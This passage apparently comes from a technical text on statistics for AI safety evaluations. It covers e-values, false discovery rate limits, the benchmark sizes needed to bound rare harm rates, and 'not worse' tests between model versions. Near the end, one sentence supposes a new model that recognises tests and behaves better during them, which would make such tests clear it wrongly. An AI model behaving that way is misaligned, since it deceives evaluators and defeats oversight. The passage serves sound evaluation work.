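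A flag is often missing because the probe was too small. The 300-prompt probe with 15 discordant pairs could not have reached an e-value of 200 with the bet on 0.7, even if the new model had done worse in all 15. Its missing flag carries no information, because the flag would have been missing whether or not the behaviour had worsened. The FDR limit does not guard against such misses, since a method that never flagged anything would have an FDR of zero.

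### Rare harms

The problem is worst for harms that occur once in thousands of answers. In July 2026, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test with no harmful answers should change a reader's beliefs. She compares an elevated harm rate p_u with an acceptable rate p_s. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the odds in favour of the elevated rate are multiplied by

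$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

The reciprocal of this ratio is an e-value against the null hypothesis that the harm rate is at least p_u. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, each harmless answer multiplies the e-value by 0.995/0.99 ≈ 1.005, and each harmful one halves it.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the same number as the AdvBench benchmark. The table applies her formula to several elevated rates, with the acceptable rate set at half the elevated rate in each case.

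| Elevated harm rate | Chance of no harm in 520 prompts at that rate | E-value from a clean result | Clean prompts needed for an e-value of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%. With 95% confidence, the harm rate on prompts of this kind is below 0.57%, or about one answer in 174. Dividing three by the number of prompts is a rule of thumb that gives nearly the same limit.

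Kaur also calculates that, with at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't double the odds in favour of the acceptable rate if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, because reliable estimates don't exist. But if a harm might be this rare, she argues that developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

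Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit for one. According to Kaur, an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,679 prompts per model to detect a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power. With 520 prompts, its power is only 22.6%. For a probe to have an even chance of being one of ten that e-BH flags, the calculation used at the start gives about 6,200 prompts, if the two models fail independently. For harm rates a hundred times lower, it gives more than 600,000.

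All of these figures assume independent prompts. If a benchmark has ten variants of each template and their results have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur estimates that the prompts carry about half as much information as the same number of independent prompts. Multiple answers to one prompt raise a similar problem. In its Claude 2 model card, Anthropic reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to harmful behaviour. Users receive individual answers, so the rate per answer matters too, but Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

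Better elicitation can do more than a larger benchmark. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.9/0.1 = 9. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts for the same effect. The percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and a developer would have to estimate the real rates by running the campaign on models known to be safe or unsafe. A campaign of a hundred connected attempts also counts as only one trial. Another option is a stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers, which makes the event less rare but means that a flag covers those answers too.

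### Testing for "not worse"

To show that a behaviour has not worsened by much, the evaluator has to reverse the null hypothesis. The new null is that the new model's failure rate is at least δ higher than the baseline's. She bets against it by multiplying her money for each prompt by

$$1+\lambda(\delta-D),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le\frac{1}{1-\delta},$$

where D is again the new model's result minus the baseline's. Under the reversed null, D has a mean of at least δ, so the factor's expected value is at most 1. Every prompt on which the models agree now adds a little evidence that the new model is not worse.

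She can run e-BH on these e-values to get a list of cleared behaviours. Suppose the models are equally good, differ on 5% of prompts, and δ is two percentage points. With the best stake, the e-value typically reaches 10 after about 610 prompts. If 150 of the 200 behaviours can be cleared, the e-BH threshold is 13.3, which takes about 690 prompts per probe. If the new model is one point worse, which is still within the margin, reaching 13.3 takes about 2,700 prompts.

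An FDR limit of 0.1 is too lenient for many uses of such a list, since 15 of 150 cleared behaviours could have worsened by the margin or more. Lowering the limit to 0.01 raises the threshold to 133, and each probe then needs about 1,300 prompts if the models are equally good. For the most dangerous behaviours, the evaluator may prefer to limit the FWER.

Some faults that don't cause false flags can make the reversed test wrongly clear a behaviour. In the earlier example, the judge's mistakes shrink every gap to 77% of its true size, which only makes flags harder to get. But in the reversed test, a true gap of 2.5 points would look like 1.9, and with enough data the evaluator would clear a behaviour that had worsened by more than her margin. A new model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would have the same effect.

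The margin also has to suit the behaviour. If the baseline gives dangerous instructions in 0.1% of answers, a margin of two percentage points would let the new model do so about twenty times as often and still be cleared. With a margin of 0.1 points, the behaviour would need about 11,500 prompts to join a list of 150 cleared behaviours, assuming the two models are equally good and fail independently. With a harm rate of 0.001% and a margin of 0.001 points, it would need over a million.
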